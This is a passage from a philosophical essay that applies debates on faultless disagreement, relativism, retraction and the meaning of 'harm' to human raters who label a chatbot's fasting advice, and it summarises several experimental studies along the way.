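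Huw Price argues that a community without the strict norm would be worse off, because people pool what they know by discussing disagreements, and they have little reason to do so if they don't think a disagreement reveals an error. Kölbel agrees that this is a good reason to keep the strict norm for most subjects, but not all. Price's point applies to rating projects too, since a team that treated every split label as faultless would have little reason to check whether one rater had overlooked a warning.

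### Four kinds of mistake

The proof is about false beliefs, but raters can also go wrong in other ways. A rater who skims the fasting reply and misses its warnings has judged carelessly. A rater who reads every word but concludes from one cousin's collapse that most users will collapse has an unjustified belief. Ana and Ben have made neither mistake, but even a careful, well-supported belief can be false, for example if it relies on a study with secretly fabricated data.

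A verdict can also be false by the rater's own standards. Suppose Ben excuses a risky plan only if its medical warnings are correct. He checks the warnings in a reply carefully and excuses the plan, but one warning is wrong because of an error in a reputable textbook. Ben had good reason to trust the warning, but his label is still wrong by his own standard, and he would want to change it if he found out, whatever Ana thought.

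Some objectivists use these distinctions to allow for faultless disagreement. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that disagreement can be faultless even when there is one true answer. As Michele Palmira explains in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Schafer proposes a rule for forming beliefs about art: when a work produces a certain response in you, form the corresponding belief, other things being equal. Two people with different sensibilities can both follow the rule and contradict each other. One of them believes something false, but neither has broken the rule. Hu (2018), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a newer version of this idea.

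Kölbel finds it puzzling that a flawless method could lead an informed person to a false belief. If the method is that unreliable, he says, a flawless thinker should not have formed a view. Palmira objects that Schafer's test for faultless disagreement covers too much. Suppose a demon tampers with someone's eyesight so that when she looks at a courtyard, she can't see the tree in it. She trusts her eyes, as people should, and denies that there is a tree. By Schafer's test, her disagreement with a normal observer is faultless, so this kind of faultlessness isn't limited to matters of taste or value.

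People who supervise raters may still find this notion useful for identifying who needs more training. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe Ana's label or Ben's.

### Do Ana and Ben still disagree?

On Kölbel's definition, Ana and Ben disagree because one believes what the other disbelieves. The "Joe is sitting" example showed that this isn't enough for disagreement, and MacFarlane tries to say what else is needed.

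Two people don't necessarily disagree when one accepts a claim the other rejects and their verdicts are not both accurate. Suppose Mary accepts at noon that Socrates is sitting, Tom rejects it at midnight, and Socrates was sitting at both times. Mary is right and Tom is wrong, but they don't disagree, because they were thinking about different times.

A stricter condition for disagreement is that the two verdicts could not both be accurate. Mary and Tom don't meet it, since Socrates might have stood up in between. But the condition gives the wrong result for claims that are true at all times. If Mary accepts at noon that the number of flies in the room is either odd or even, and Tom rejects this at midnight, his rejection can't be accurate. The condition therefore counts them as disagreeing, even though they again had different times in mind. MacFarlane admits that he has no complete definition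 and uses the stricter condition as the best available.

By that condition, Ana and Ben don't disagree under Kölbel's proposal, because their verdicts can both be accurate. They do disagree under MacFarlane's relativism, but only because no assessor can call both verdicts accurate. MacFarlane accepts this, and Palmira points out that he doesn't use faultless disagreement to argue for relativism.

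Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, who defend contextualism, think that in general, the more we feel that nobody is at fault, the less we feel that there is a disagreement. *Talking with Vultures* (Ferrari and Wright 2017) discusses their example of a garden party, which Herman says will be fun and John says won't. If John means that Herman won't enjoy himself, they disagree and one of them is wrong. If Herman is talking only about himself and John mistakenly thinks Herman is including him, neither need be wrong about the party, but they don't contradict each other.

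Ferrari and Wright reply that this ignores the most important case, in which both people speak from their own taste and still take themselves to disagree. They also suggest a test for whether a word's content shifts with the speaker. "Nearby" does shift, so if two people on separate phone calls ask someone whether a place is nearby, that person can truthfully answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. But they find it very strange for a waiter to tell a newcomer that the sushi isn't delicious at all, then assure a regular customer that it is excellent and explain that he was only answering the newcomer. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask Carla whether the fasting reply is harmful. She knows their standards, so she tells Ana that it is and Ben that it isn't. An indexical contextualist should say that she answered both truthfully, but most people would call her two-faced.

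Ferrari and Wright concede that the test is crude and that a determined contextualist may see nothing wrong with the waiter. The test also can't distinguish objectivism from relativism, since on either view Carla should have given the same answer twice.

### Can Ana think Ben's verdict is as good as hers?

Wright thinks that people who argue about taste often accept something stronger than faultlessness, which he calls parity. Each party holds on to their own opinion and at the same time acknowledges that the other's is just as good. Ferrari (2016), in *Relativism, Faultlessness and Parity*, argues that relativists have trouble explaining how anyone could do this. He builds on an argument by Mark Richard about two people who prefer different cheeses. Applied to the raters, it runs as follows:

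1. Ana believes that the reply is harmful, so she must also accept that this is true.
2. Ben believes that the reply is not harmful.
3. So Ana must accept that Ben believes something false.
4. Anyone who believes something false is mistaken.
5. So Ana must regard Ben as mistaken, and can't think his verdict is as good as hers.

Richard concluded from this kind of argument that relativists can't allow faultless disagreement at all. Ferrari thinks that conclusion is too strong, because someone who takes no side can still say that each rater has judged correctly by their own standards. The argument only limits what Ana and Ben can say about each other while they keep their verdicts.

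MacFarlane rejects the fourth step. Ben's verdict is false by Ana's standards, but he has broken the rule for judging only if it is false by his own, and it isn't. So Ana can tell him that he is wrong about the reply, even though he judged as he should have.

Ferrari then asks what she should think of Ben's standard. If she thinks it is worse than hers, she can hardly regard a verdict based on it as equally good. If she thinks it is just as good, it is unclear in what sense she is committed to her own, since Ben's permits a belief she calls false. Ferrari presents this as a demand for a fuller account of standards, not as a refutation.

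In *Parity, Faultlessness, and Relativism*, Zeman answers that relativists never promised parity. Peter Lasersohn, for example, wrote that these disagreements seem faultless only when we step back and adopt nobody's standard. Zeman also finds no evidence that parity is part of how ordinary people think about disputes over taste, or that they believe in faultlessness because they believe in parity. Ferrari has asked relativists to argue that parity is not part of ordinary thinking, but Zeman replies that the burden of proof lies with those who claim it is.

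Zeman is right that a theory can't be faulted for failing to do what nobody claimed it would. Still, anyone drawn to relativism hoping to call both labels correct will be disappointed. A manager can observe that Ana and Ben have each followed their own standards, but this doesn't tell her whether the reply is harmful. To answer that, she has to apply a standard, and then she must reject one of the labels.

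Suikkanen reports a doubt about why opposition should make anyone reconsider, and it also arises here. According to *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision*, a faultless disagreement of the relativist's kind never rationally requires either party to change their mind. This is less worrying in practice, because raters don't know in advance that a disagreement is faultless. Until Ana has checked that Ben read the same warnings and expects the same risks, his label gives her a reason to look at the output again.

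Ferrari's question about standards is harder to avoid when a standard is eccentric. Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, compares two disputes about music. If Dave prefers Mozart to Beethoven and Eve prefers Beethoven, perhaps neither is at fault. But if Eve says that "Three Blind Mice" is better than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, most people will think she has made a mistake. If Eve's standard really ranks the nursery rhyme higher, relativists who equate being faultless with judging truly by one's own standards must treat the two cases alike. They would also have to excuse a rater who objects to any mention of food and labels a soup recipe harmful. They can say that nearly everyone will judge the label inaccurate, but not that the rater has broken the rule for judging.

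Baker proposes instead that the verdicts of ideal critics determine what is true, and that some claims are neither true nor false. Applied to ratings, this might mean that "harmful" is true of a reply if all ideal raters would apply it, false if none would, and neither if they would split. The verdict on the soup would then be wrong, but Ana and Ben could both be blameless. However, someone has to say which raters are ideal, and Ana and Ben may disagree about that too.

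### Are they arguing about how to use the word?

In a 2013 paper, the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell offered another explanation of such disputes. They argued that people often apply a word to push for a particular way of using it, which they call metalinguistic negotiation. For example, two people arguing over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete may both know everything relevant about the horse and disagree only about whether "athlete" should cover animals. Each may be saying something literally true, given how they use the word. But they still disagree about how to use it, which can matter if, for instance, they are choosing the greatest athletes of the century.

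Arguments over rating guidelines often fit this description. Suppose raters must mark a reply harmful if it "encourages dangerous behaviour", and Ana and Ben meet to decide whether the fasting reply does. Ana points out that users will be fasting alone. Ben answers that a rule strict enough to count this reply as harmful would also count marathon training plans. His answer is a good argument about what the project should count as harmful, even though Ana learns nothing new about fasting from it.

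Such a dispute is also about more than the meaning of "harmful". If the developer replaced "harmful" with two labels, "risky without supervision" and "disrespects the user's choice", Ana and Ben might agree on every label and still argue about which of the two labels should count against a reply in training.

This explanation, like the shared scoreboard, works less well for raters who label alone. Ana would probably say that she is judging the reply, even though one could describe her as voting on how to use "harmful".

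Relativists can also explain why people bother to argue about standards. MacFarlane imagines a community whose members never call food delicious and only say that it tastes good to them. They would have fewer arguments, but also less pressure to develop similar tastes. He suggests that words like "delicious" are useful because they provoke disagreement, which people find uncomfortable and try to end by bringing their standards closer together. Ferrari and Wright give a similar explanation without making truth relative. In their view, people who call something delicious or funny are offering their reaction as one that others might come to share. So raters' attempts to change each other's standards don't show which account of "harmful" is correct.

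### Asking people whether both could be right

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own sense of when both sides could be right, but some researchers have asked other people. In *Could both be right?* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2017), two puppets in separate "classrooms" looked at objects of an invented kind, such as purple cylinders called pimwits. They then met in front of a new pimwit and disagreed about, for example, whether it was tall. Participants, who could see all the objects, said whether each puppet was wrong or "could be right".

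In the first experiment, one puppet had seen only shorter pimwits and the other only taller ones. All 25 adults said that both puppets could be right about "tall" and about "pretty", but only 24 per cent said this about "spotted". In the second experiment, with 33 adults, both puppets had seen the same objects. The share who said this about "tall" fell to 56 per cent, but participants still almost always said that both could be right about "pretty".

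Children tended to side with the puppet they agreed with, but became more willing with age to say that both could be right. When the puppets had seen the same objects, children of eight and nine said so in 67 per cent of trials with "pretty", 38 per cent with "tall" and 1 per cent with "spotted". They had no difficulty with the question itself, as they accepted both answers in 98 per cent of practice trials, where one puppet might call an object sparkly and the other call it round.

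People clearly distinguish between these words, but the results for "tall" make it hard to treat the question as a test for relative truth. In the first experiment, a contextualist can say that each puppet meant "tall compared with the ones I have seen", so both spoke truly and didn't contradict each other. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the puppets contradicted each other, so the answers are evidence about fault but not about disagreement. In the second experiment, every adult thought the pimwit was tall, yet over half said the puppet who denied it could be right. Foushee and Srinivasan attribute this to uncertainty about where "tall" begins. "Harmful" has an uncertain threshold too, and that alone might lead people to say that Ana and Ben could both be right.

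Zeman notes that the existing surveys, including one by Stephanie Solt on adjectives, also don't establish whether participants are judging by their own standards or stepping back from them. And adults may be giving the answer they think is polite. Foushee and Srinivasan observe that people readily say "good" is subjective and then argue about whether a film was good.

Kaiser and Rudin, in *Arguing with experts* (2021), tested whether the answer depends on who is speaking and who is being asked. They had 84 American adults read short disagreements about wine, beer, paintings and films, either between two experts or between an expert and a non-expert. Participants rated each disagreement on a scale from 1 (one person is wrong) to 6 (both can be right). Afterwards they said whether they thought expert opinions in each field were more valid than other people's.

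Most participants thought everyone's opinion was equally valid. For wine and art, they rated the disagreements as more faultless than did participants who gave experts more weight. For beer and films, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The speakers' expertise mattered only for wine, and only to participants who valued wine experts. These participants were more inclined to say that somebody was wrong when a novice disagreed with an expert than when two experts disagreed.

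The adjectives can't explain the difference between wine and beer, because Kaiser and Rudin used the same ones for both. Their earlier work found that answers also vary with how widely people share an opinion about a food. They conclude that faultlessness is not a stable property of words like "tasty", and that theories that give such words no special kind of meaning are therefore more attractive than they seemed.

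The results undermine any direct inference from "both could be right" to relative truth, but relativists can accommodate them. A participant who defers to wine experts has a standard by which the novice's verdict is probably false, and relativists expect her to apply it. Kölbel's *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise* (2016) defends a view of this general kind and tries to explain why some people still seem to be experts. Objectivists can say more simply that the participant thinks experts notice things that novices miss.

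If a developer asked the public whether Ana and Ben could both be right, people might well answer differently after learning that Ana was a doctor, even though "harmful" meant the same as before. A more informative survey would vary who the raters were and include separate questions about whether they contradict each other and whether either has made a mistake.

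## Must a rater whose standards change take back the old verdict?

People dispute whether Ana and Ben contradict each other, and surveys haven't settled it. MacFarlane's preferred test for relativism needs only one person. Suppose Ben labels the fasting reply "not harmful" in March. By September he has learned nothing new about fasting, but he has adopted Ana's stricter standard. He would now label the same reply "harmful", and he has to decide whether to take back his March label.

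### Two theories that give the same advice

As long as people only give verdicts, relativism and nonindexical contextualism recommend the same ones. MacFarlane's 2011 essay proves this with a short construction, which starts from the rule about assertion that suits a relativist best:

- **Assertion rule:** assert S in context c only if S is true as used at c and assessed from c.

This tells Ben to go by the standards he has at the time, so he should choose "not harmful" in March and "harmful" in September. Now take any relativist theory, T, and build a second theory, T*, out of it:

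- T*: S is true as used at c and assessed from c′ if and only if, according to T, S is true as used at c and assessed from c.

The second half of this definition doesn't mention c′, so on T* a later assessor makes no difference. According to T, Ben's March label is accurate as assessed in March and inaccurate as assessed in September, whereas T* counts it as accurate as assessed at either time, which is what nonindexical contextualists think. But the assertion rule applies only to people assessing their own words as they speak, and in those cases T and T* always agree, so Ben's labels can't be evidence for one theory over the other, however many he gives.

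### What should a speaker aim at?

The philosopher Gareth Evans had raised a similar worry in an essay on tense. He asked what speakers should aim at if they believe that a single utterance can be correct now and incorrect later. They might aim to be correct when they speak, or for as much of the future as possible. Any such aim sets a test that the utterance passes or fails once and for all, so correctness that changes over time seems to have no use.

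If Ben could say only what is true as assessed from every context, he could never call the fasting reply harmful or harmless, because each label would be false by somebody's standards. That rule is too strict. Requiring truth as assessed from only some context would be too lax, because he could then use either label. MacFarlane's assertion rule uses the speaker's own context. Under that rule, Ben was entitled to his label in March, and nothing that happens later changes that. MacFarlane argues that relative truth still has a use, because people also have to decide what to do about things they have already said.

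Crispin Wright makes a related demand, known as the manifestation challenge. If the truth of "harmful" is relative to the assessor, relativists must say what in people's use of the word shows this. MacFarlane again points to how people treat their earlier assertions. People generally try to follow the rules of their language and have some sense of what those rules require, so two theories that differ about the rules should also make different predictions about what people will do.

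### The retraction rule

The rule that MacFarlane adds uses both contexts:

- **Retraction rule:** if S is not true as used at c and assessed from c′, then someone who asserted S at c must, at c′, take the assertion back.

On T, Ben has to withdraw his March label in September, but on T* he can let it stand, because it was accurate when he gave it and still is.

MacFarlane applies the rule to his childhood remark about fish sticks. He says he would take it back if someone reminded him of it. He wouldn't reply that they were tasty then and aren't any more, since that would suggest that the recipe had changed. He also wouldn't say he had only meant that they were tasty to him, because at the time he thought he was disagreeing with adults who disliked them. Taking the remark back cancels the commitments that came with it, such as having to defend it when challenged, but it doesn't mean admitting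 that he shouldn't have made it.

Other philosophers have different intuitions. Teresa Marques gives the example of someone who no longer finds the children's cartoon *Pocoyo* funny but insists they weren't wrong at three, when they thought it was the funniest thing in the world. That seems a sensible thing to say.

Even if everyone sided with MacFarlane, that wouldn't favour relativism over objectivism. Wyatt and Ulatowski find in *Taste predicates and retraction data* that objectivists should expect retraction too. An objectivist who now thinks fish sticks are not tasty also thinks they never were, and that the childhood remark was therefore false from the start. To separate the two views, researchers would also have to ask whether the child had made a mistake.

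### Fish sticks in the laboratory

Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, turned the example into three experiments. Of the 747 people who took part online, 548 remained after Kneer excluded those who were inattentive, answered too fast or weren't native English speakers. In the main story, five-year-old John loves fish sticks and tells his sister Sally that they are delicious. Twenty years later he no longer likes them. For some participants, Sally then says that his old claim was false, and for others that he is "required to take back" what he said.

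Participants rated how much they agreed with Sally on a scale from 1 to 7. Their agreement averaged 2.24 when she said the old claim was "false" and 2.77 when she said the speaker was "required to take back" the claim, both well below the midpoint of 4. The averages for a story about whether building sandcastles is fun were 2.21 and 2.34. Because a duty to retract might fade over twenty years, Kneer also tested a story about salmon in which only a few weeks passed, and the averages were 2.41 and 2.51.

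The third experiment added versions of the stories in which the speaker's taste never changed. These are the averages across all three stories:

| The speaker's taste | "What you said was false" | "You are required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then, dislikes it now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Liked it then and still does | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Disliked it then and still does | 5.96 | 4.25 |

The middle column counts against relativism. People readily called a taste claim false if the speaker had never liked the food, but not if the speaker had liked it and then changed. They seem to have judged John's remark by the taste he had when he made it, as contextualists predict. A relativist could reply that the participants were assessors too, so those who enjoy fish sticks ought to call the remark true whatever John now thinks. But if participants had judged by their own tastes, the bottom row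 should have been low as well.

The right-hand column is harder to interpret. When the speaker had never liked the food, nearly everyone thought the claim was false, yet agreement that it had to be taken back was not significantly above the midpoint. Kneer concludes that no retraction rule governs assertion. But "required" may also be too strong a word for small talk about food. If people won't say that a false claim must be withdrawn, their refusal to say so when the speaker's taste has changed is little evidence about whether a change of taste calls for retraction.

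### Bubble gum and the direction of change

Dinges and Zakkou (2020), in *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates*, left retraction aside and asked people what they themselves would say. They avoided words like "required" and "permissible" because people might think of manners, morals or prudence instead of the rules of language. Their 289 participants imagined trying a new bubble gum called Yumble, telling a friend whether it was tasty, and changing their minds within weeks. They then imagined the friend reminding them of their earlier words, and rated two replies from 0 to 100 for how likely they would be to give each one. The replies were "What I said was false" and "What I said was true", each followed by their new opinion of the gum.

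Those who had gone from disliking Yumble to liking it gave "false" an average of 54 and "true" 38. Those who had gone the other way gave "false" 43 and "true" 47, a difference that was not statistically significant. Although these averages are middling, individual participants had firm opinions, rating the two replies more than 50 points apart on average. They were not simply confused, since they clearly preferred "true" when the original remark was "I find Yumble tasty" or "I don't find Yumble tasty".

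Dinges and Zakkou propose that "tasty" has both a contextualist and a relativist reading, and that people were split because nothing in the story indicated which was meant. They suggest that the direction of the change mattered because listeners tend to assume the harsher of two possible meanings. "Yumble isn't tasty" is harsher on the relativist reading because it invites the friend to reject the gum too, while on the contextualist reading it only reports the speaker's dislike.

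Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, objects that the contextualist reply was badly worded. "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty" sounds like a contradiction, even to a contextualist. Kneer replaced the second sentence with "At the time I didn't find Yumble tasty" and did not change the relativist reply. The average for the "true" reply rose above 80, and the average for the "false" reply fell below 25. When participants had to choose one reply or neither, more than three quarters chose "true". The effect of direction disappeared in one of Kneer's experiments and was small and reversed in another, so it may not be real.

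However, the new wording also favours standing by the old remark. "I didn't find Yumble tasty" is a report about the speaker, and Dinges and Zakkou had already shown that people stand by such reports. Someone who reads the new reply may decide that the original remark was such a report too. The same is true of a further version in which both replies said "tasty to me". The results show that people readily treat an old taste claim as a report about the speaker when the wording encourages it, but not how they would treat Ben's label, which doesn't mention Ben.

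### What does "required to take back" measure?

Whether people agree that a speaker should take back a claim can depend on one word in the question. Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin tested claims about what might be the case, which MacFarlane thinks are relative to the assessor's information. In their story, Sally cannot know where Joe is and says that he might be in Boston. George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Participants mostly denied that what Sally said was false but agreed that it would be appropriate for her to take it back. Kneer reran the story with 159 people. Agreement averaged 5.75 that taking it back would be "appropriate" but 3.41 that Sally was "required" to do so.

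People can evidently have reasons to withdraw a remark that they don't consider false. Knobe and Yalcin suggest that Sally would take hers back so that nobody goes on treating Boston as a possibility. Justin Khoo makes a similar point about rejecting other people's remarks. If one person says that Jim ate some of the cookies and another replies "No, he ate all of them", the reply rejects a remark that was true but misleading. So a finding that people think Ben should take back his March label wouldn't by itself show that they think the label was false.

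Kneer adds a more general argument against the retraction rule. In a study of more than a thousand people in the United States, Germany and Japan, participants thought that a speaker should make a well-supported claim even if it is false. Kneer argues that it would be odd to have a stricter standard for keeping a claim than for making it. But people often accept this difference. A doctor may be right to give a diagnosis on the available evidence and still have to withdraw it when a test comes back negative.

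Whether people expect a retraction also seems to depend on the audience. In *Retraction in public settings* (Almagro, Bordonaba-Plou and Villanueva, 2023), 69 Spanish students read four stories about people whose statements turned out to be wrong or who later changed their view. In one, a former professional basketball player says that the young player Luka Dončić is lousy, either on prime-time television or at a friend's house, and Dončić goes on to become a star. The students rated from 1 to 7 whether the speaker should retract. For value judgements like this one, the average rating was about 5.3 when the speaker had made the judgement in public and 4.4 when in private.

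The sample was small, and the researchers estimated that the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. The basketball story also isn't a clean case of changed standards, because the speaker has seen several seasons of new evidence. Almagro and colleagues say their results don't support relativism. A duty to correct the public record could exist on any account of what "lousy" means. But the results suggest that studies of private chats about food underestimate how often people expect a retraction.

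### Could relativists drop or loosen the rule?

Wyatt and Ulatowski think that relativists never needed the retraction rule. In their example, Paul, who is twenty, says that McDonald's fries are disgusting because they are too salty. He knows that people become less sensitive to salt as they age, so he will probably disagree with himself one day. If his remark committed him to defending it by every standard he will ever have, he shouldn't make it, but it is an ordinary thing to say. They conclude that his assertion commits him to defending it only by his current standards, so he doesn't have to take it back if his taste changes. On this view, relativists should expect the low ratings for "required to take back".

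The argument is weaker if Paul is committed to either defending the remark or withdrawing it, because he can keep that commitment at eighty by withdrawing it. And if Wyatt and Ulatowski are right, retraction no longer separates relativism from nonindexical contextualism. They accept this and propose asking instead whether the older Paul would be correct to call his former claim false. Relativists should say yes and nonindexical contextualists no. But that is very close to Kneer's other question, on which the average was 2.24, so relativists would still have to explain away that result.

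Zeman offers one explanation in *Disagreement, Retraction, and the Importance of Perspective*. The experimenters told participants that John's taste had changed but didn't make sure they judged from his new point of view. Anyone who imagined themselves as the five-year-old would see nothing to take back. Zeman thinks a relativist could allow for this by letting assessors adopt the standards of the original context when the original speaker's situation is what matters. A relativist could also weaken the retraction rule, so that retraction is appropriate but not required, or limit the rule to certain cases. Zeman mentions these options but doesn't defend them in the paper.

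Kneer objects that such repairs make the theory flexible enough to fit any answer, so it no longer predicts which answer people will give. That objection is fair unless relativists can say in advance which standard people will use. The setting might help them do this. Someone reminiscing about childhood has little reason to judge a remark by adult standards, but someone deciding whether to rely on an old label has good reason to judge it by current ones.

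### An old dataset under a new policy

Developers face a version of Ben's problem whenever they tighten a policy. Suppose that under an old policy a plan for fasting up to a week counted as "not harmful" if it included medical warnings. The five-day fasting reply got that label. The developer then adopts the rule that any plan for fasting longer than two days is harmful, and Carla audits the old dataset. She could write three different things beside the fasting reply:

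- "The old label was wrong."
- "The old label was right under the old policy."
- "We are replacing the old label for present use."

The second remark is true on every account, because it means only that the rater applied a rule correctly. The third reports a decision, which the developer could make whether or not it thought the old label was true. The accounts disagree only about the first, and only if "not harmful" was a claim about harm rather than shorthand for "permitted by our policy". Suppose it was a claim about harm, that the raters who made it sincerely held the old standard, and that Carla sincerely holds the new one.

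| Account | Was the old label wrong? | Does the change of standard require a retraction? |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | Yes, if the reply was harmful all along; if not, the new label is wrong | Yes, if the new standard shows that the old label was false |
| Indexical contextualism | No, it was about the old standard | No |
| Nonindexical contextualism | No, it was accurate by the standard of the time | No |
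| Relativism | Yes, as assessed by Carla, though the rater was right to give it | Yes on MacFarlane's rule, no according to Wyatt and Ulatowski |
| Expressivism | Carla rejects the attitude it voiced, but it misdescribed nothing | No |

MacFarlane doubts that expressivists can make sense of taking back an attitude. Wyatt and Ulatowski answer with the example of a woman who congratulates a friend on getting a job, learns that she misheard and he had robbed a shop, and takes back her congratulations. A rater could presumably take back an expression of approval in the same way, even if a change of attitude alone doesn't oblige them to.

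The three remarks also have different practical uses. Suppose Carla finds 45 plans for fasts of two to seven days, all labelled "not harmful", and five of them lack medical warnings. All 45 need a new label, but only those five were mislabelled under the old policy. Logging "45 labels corrected" would make the old raters look nine times as careless as they were. If one rater made all five mistakes, it would also hide that rater's need for more training.

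Whether the old label must be taken back also depends on who asserted it. The retraction rule applies to people who made a claim and now assess it by different standards. If Ben gave the label and still thinks the reply is harmless, even MacFarlane's rule doesn't require him to take it back. But the developer may have made the same claim, for instance by announcing that the chatbot's fasting advice was not harmful. Replacing the labels in a database doesn't withdraw that announcement. Under MacFarlane's rule, the developer must now withdraw it, and objectivists who think the stricter standard is right will agree. Contextualists can let the announcement stand, because it was true by the standard of the time.

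## Do "harmful" and "helpful" work like "tasty"?

Most of the evidence about faultless disagreement and retraction comes from words like "tasty", "pretty" and "fun". It applies to Ana's label only if "harmful" works the same way, and "harmful" seems to work differently. Calling fish sticks tasty leaves little open except whose taste counts, but calling a reply harmful leaves open who would get hurt, how badly, how likely that is, and what would have happened without the reply. Two raters can fill in those details differently and give opposite labels without disagreeing about anything.

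### What the two words leave open

A healthy adult asked for the fasting plan, but a rater may picture everyone likely to type the same question, including teenagers and people with eating disorders. As with the user on insulin, two raters who have different people in mind can both be right. "Tasty" involves a similar but smaller gap between one person and a wider group. Kaiser and Lee (2019), in *On the generalizability of subjective opinions*, quote the linguist Hazel Pearson's view that people use "tasty" to say that something is tasty to people in general, based on their own experience of it. Raters may also have people in general in mind, but they can call the plan harmful without having done the five-day fast themselves.

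"Harmful" also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. The raters read the plan before anyone has followed it, so the word could mean that the plan will probably hurt the user, or only that it could. A rater who means the second will have to call many replies harmful, including most recipes that involve a sharp knife. The word also leaves open whether the harm must be as severe as a fractured skull or could be as minor as a headache.

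Harm in some respect also differs from harm overall. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) gives the example of a parent who holds a struggling child still for a vaccination. The parent harms the child in one respect, but probably not overall. In the study Ben cites, about a fifth of participants had headaches. Ben can grant that the plan is harmful in that respect and still deny that it is harmful overall.

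A reply is helpful to a particular person with a particular aim. The fasting reply helps someone who wants to get through five days without food, but it may not help him at all if his real aim is to keep weight off for good. Raters who differ only because they had different aims in mind have no dispute, unlike raters who disagree about a fact, such as whether fasting keeps weight off.

What the user asks for can also differ from what is good for him. Suppose he had added that he wanted no medical lectures. The warnings would then make the reply less helpful judged by his request, but perhaps more helpful judged by his interests. A developer can tell raters which measure to use. Judging by his request mostly takes careful reading, but to judge by his interests, raters have to decide what is good for him, which raises the same questions as "harmful".

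"Harmful" and "helpful" aren't exact opposites, since a reply can help a user pursue an aim that harms him. People may also weigh harms differently from benefits. Shiffrin (2012) points out in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing benefits of the same size or larger. A rater who agrees won't let a reply's benefits cancel out equal risks.

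These gaps suggest a test for any split label: write out the verdict with every gap filled, then ask the raters again. For the fasting reply, the full version might be:

> If a healthy adult follows this plan alone at home, he has a 2 per cent chance of fainting, and otherwise will probably suffer nothing worse than hunger and a headache. On balance, his prospects are worse than if the chatbot had declined to answer and he had dropped the idea.

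Suppose ten raters had split evenly over the bare word "harmful". Of the five who said "harmful", two were thinking of teenagers, and one meant only that somebody could conceivably get hurt. Those three reject the full version, so only Ana and one other rater still accept it, although nobody's standards have changed. The three had seemed to agree with Ana, so the test can reveal false agreement as well as false disagreement.

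### Worse off than what?

The full version compares two outcomes because that is how most philosophers understand harm. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, thinks the following account is probably the most widely held:

- **Counterfactual account:** an event harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened.

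Whether an act harms or helps someone depends on how they fare compared with what would have happened otherwise, which may differ from how things were before. Suppose a dying patient's pain is getting worse, and a doctor gives a treatment that leaves the patient in more pain than before, but less than the illness would have caused. The doctor has helped, even though the patient is worse off than before.

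On this account, whether the fasting reply harms the user depends on what he would have done without it. If he would have followed an online forum's plan that had no warnings, the reply may leave him better off even if he faints once. If he would have given up on the idea, the same faint may make the reply harmful. Raters who guess differently about this disagree about a fact, though they will seldom be able to check it.

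The account has implausible implications when the victim would otherwise have suffered something worse. In Carlson's example, you break my nose with your fist, but if you hadn't, someone would have hit me with a baseball bat and injured me more. The account implies that you benefited me. In *Harming In Context*, Norcross (2005) imagines Bobby Knight, a basketball coach notorious for his temper, choking a philosopher who has annoyed him. Had Knight not been practising his anger-management techniques, he would have dismembered the man instead. It seems absurd to conclude that the choking did the philosopher no harm.

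A chatbot can be in Knight's position. Suppose a badly trained model gives a user a reckless fasting plan, and the reply it was next most likely to give would have killed him. If we compare the plan with that reply, the plan counts as a benefit. Eggleston notes that on this reading, the more malevolent people are, the more of their bad acts will count as benefits, because the alternative was probably something worse. Likewise, a worse model would have more of its bad replies counted as benefits.

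Eggleston solves this by comparing the act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, or hadn't been there. Knight then harms the philosopher, and the reckless plan harms the user if silence would have left him better off. But Norcross has a counterexample to this version too. A scientist has set up a machine that will cause a victim agony. A passer-by can press one of a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. Button 0 prevents all the pain, each higher number allows a little more, and pressing nothing lets the victim suffer the maximum. The passer-by presses 99. Norcross thinks this obviously harms the victim, who needn't have suffered at all. Eggleston insists that it benefits the victim slightly, though the choice is monstrous. Raters face a milder form of this question when a reply is slightly safer than no answer but much more dangerous than another reply the chatbot could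 easily have given.

Norcross concludes that no single comparison is right for every purpose. An act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and the conversation helps determine which one that is. In one of Norcross's examples, which Eggleston quotes, a father leaves half his estate to a son who would have inherited all of it without a will. In a conversation about the son's plans for the whole estate, it may be true that the will harmed him. In a conversation about how badly he treated his father, the natural alternative is that he gets nothing, and it may be true that the will benefited him.

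Eggleston objects that people don't use "harm" as though its meaning depended on the conversation. If Norcross were right, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." People understand at once that "here" refers to different places for different speakers, so it would be surprising if they hadn't noticed that "harm" varies too. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, answers that other words also depend on context without people noticing. A politician who tells two audiences "My proposal is popular" may be right in front of one and wrong in front of the other. People also used to believe that standards of politeness were universal, and many have since learned otherwise.

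Eggleston and Norcross don't need to settle this for rating purposes, because once the label reads "leaves the user worse off than declining to answer would have", they can agree about whether it is true. But a developer has to include the comparison. Carlson, following Ben Bradley, points out that almost any act leaves somebody worse off than one alternative and better off than another. If harm were always relative to a contrast and nothing selected the contrast, nobody could obey a rule against harming people. An instruction to avoid harmful replies has the same problem until someone says what to compare them with.

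People may disagree about which comparison is appropriate. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, presses Norcross on this point. Norcross replies with a rescuer who saved seven people from a fire but could have saved ten at greater risk. One speaker calls the act good because he thinks no one could reasonably expect more, while another expected all ten and calls it bad. Norcross suggests that the hearer understands something different from what the speaker means. Two raters could likewise differ over how good a reply they can reasonably expect from a chatbot. If both accept that the fasting reply is worse than the best available answer and better than a forum post, they agree about the reply but still disagree about which comparison the project should use. The developer can settle that in its rubric.

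### What remains when the gaps are filled

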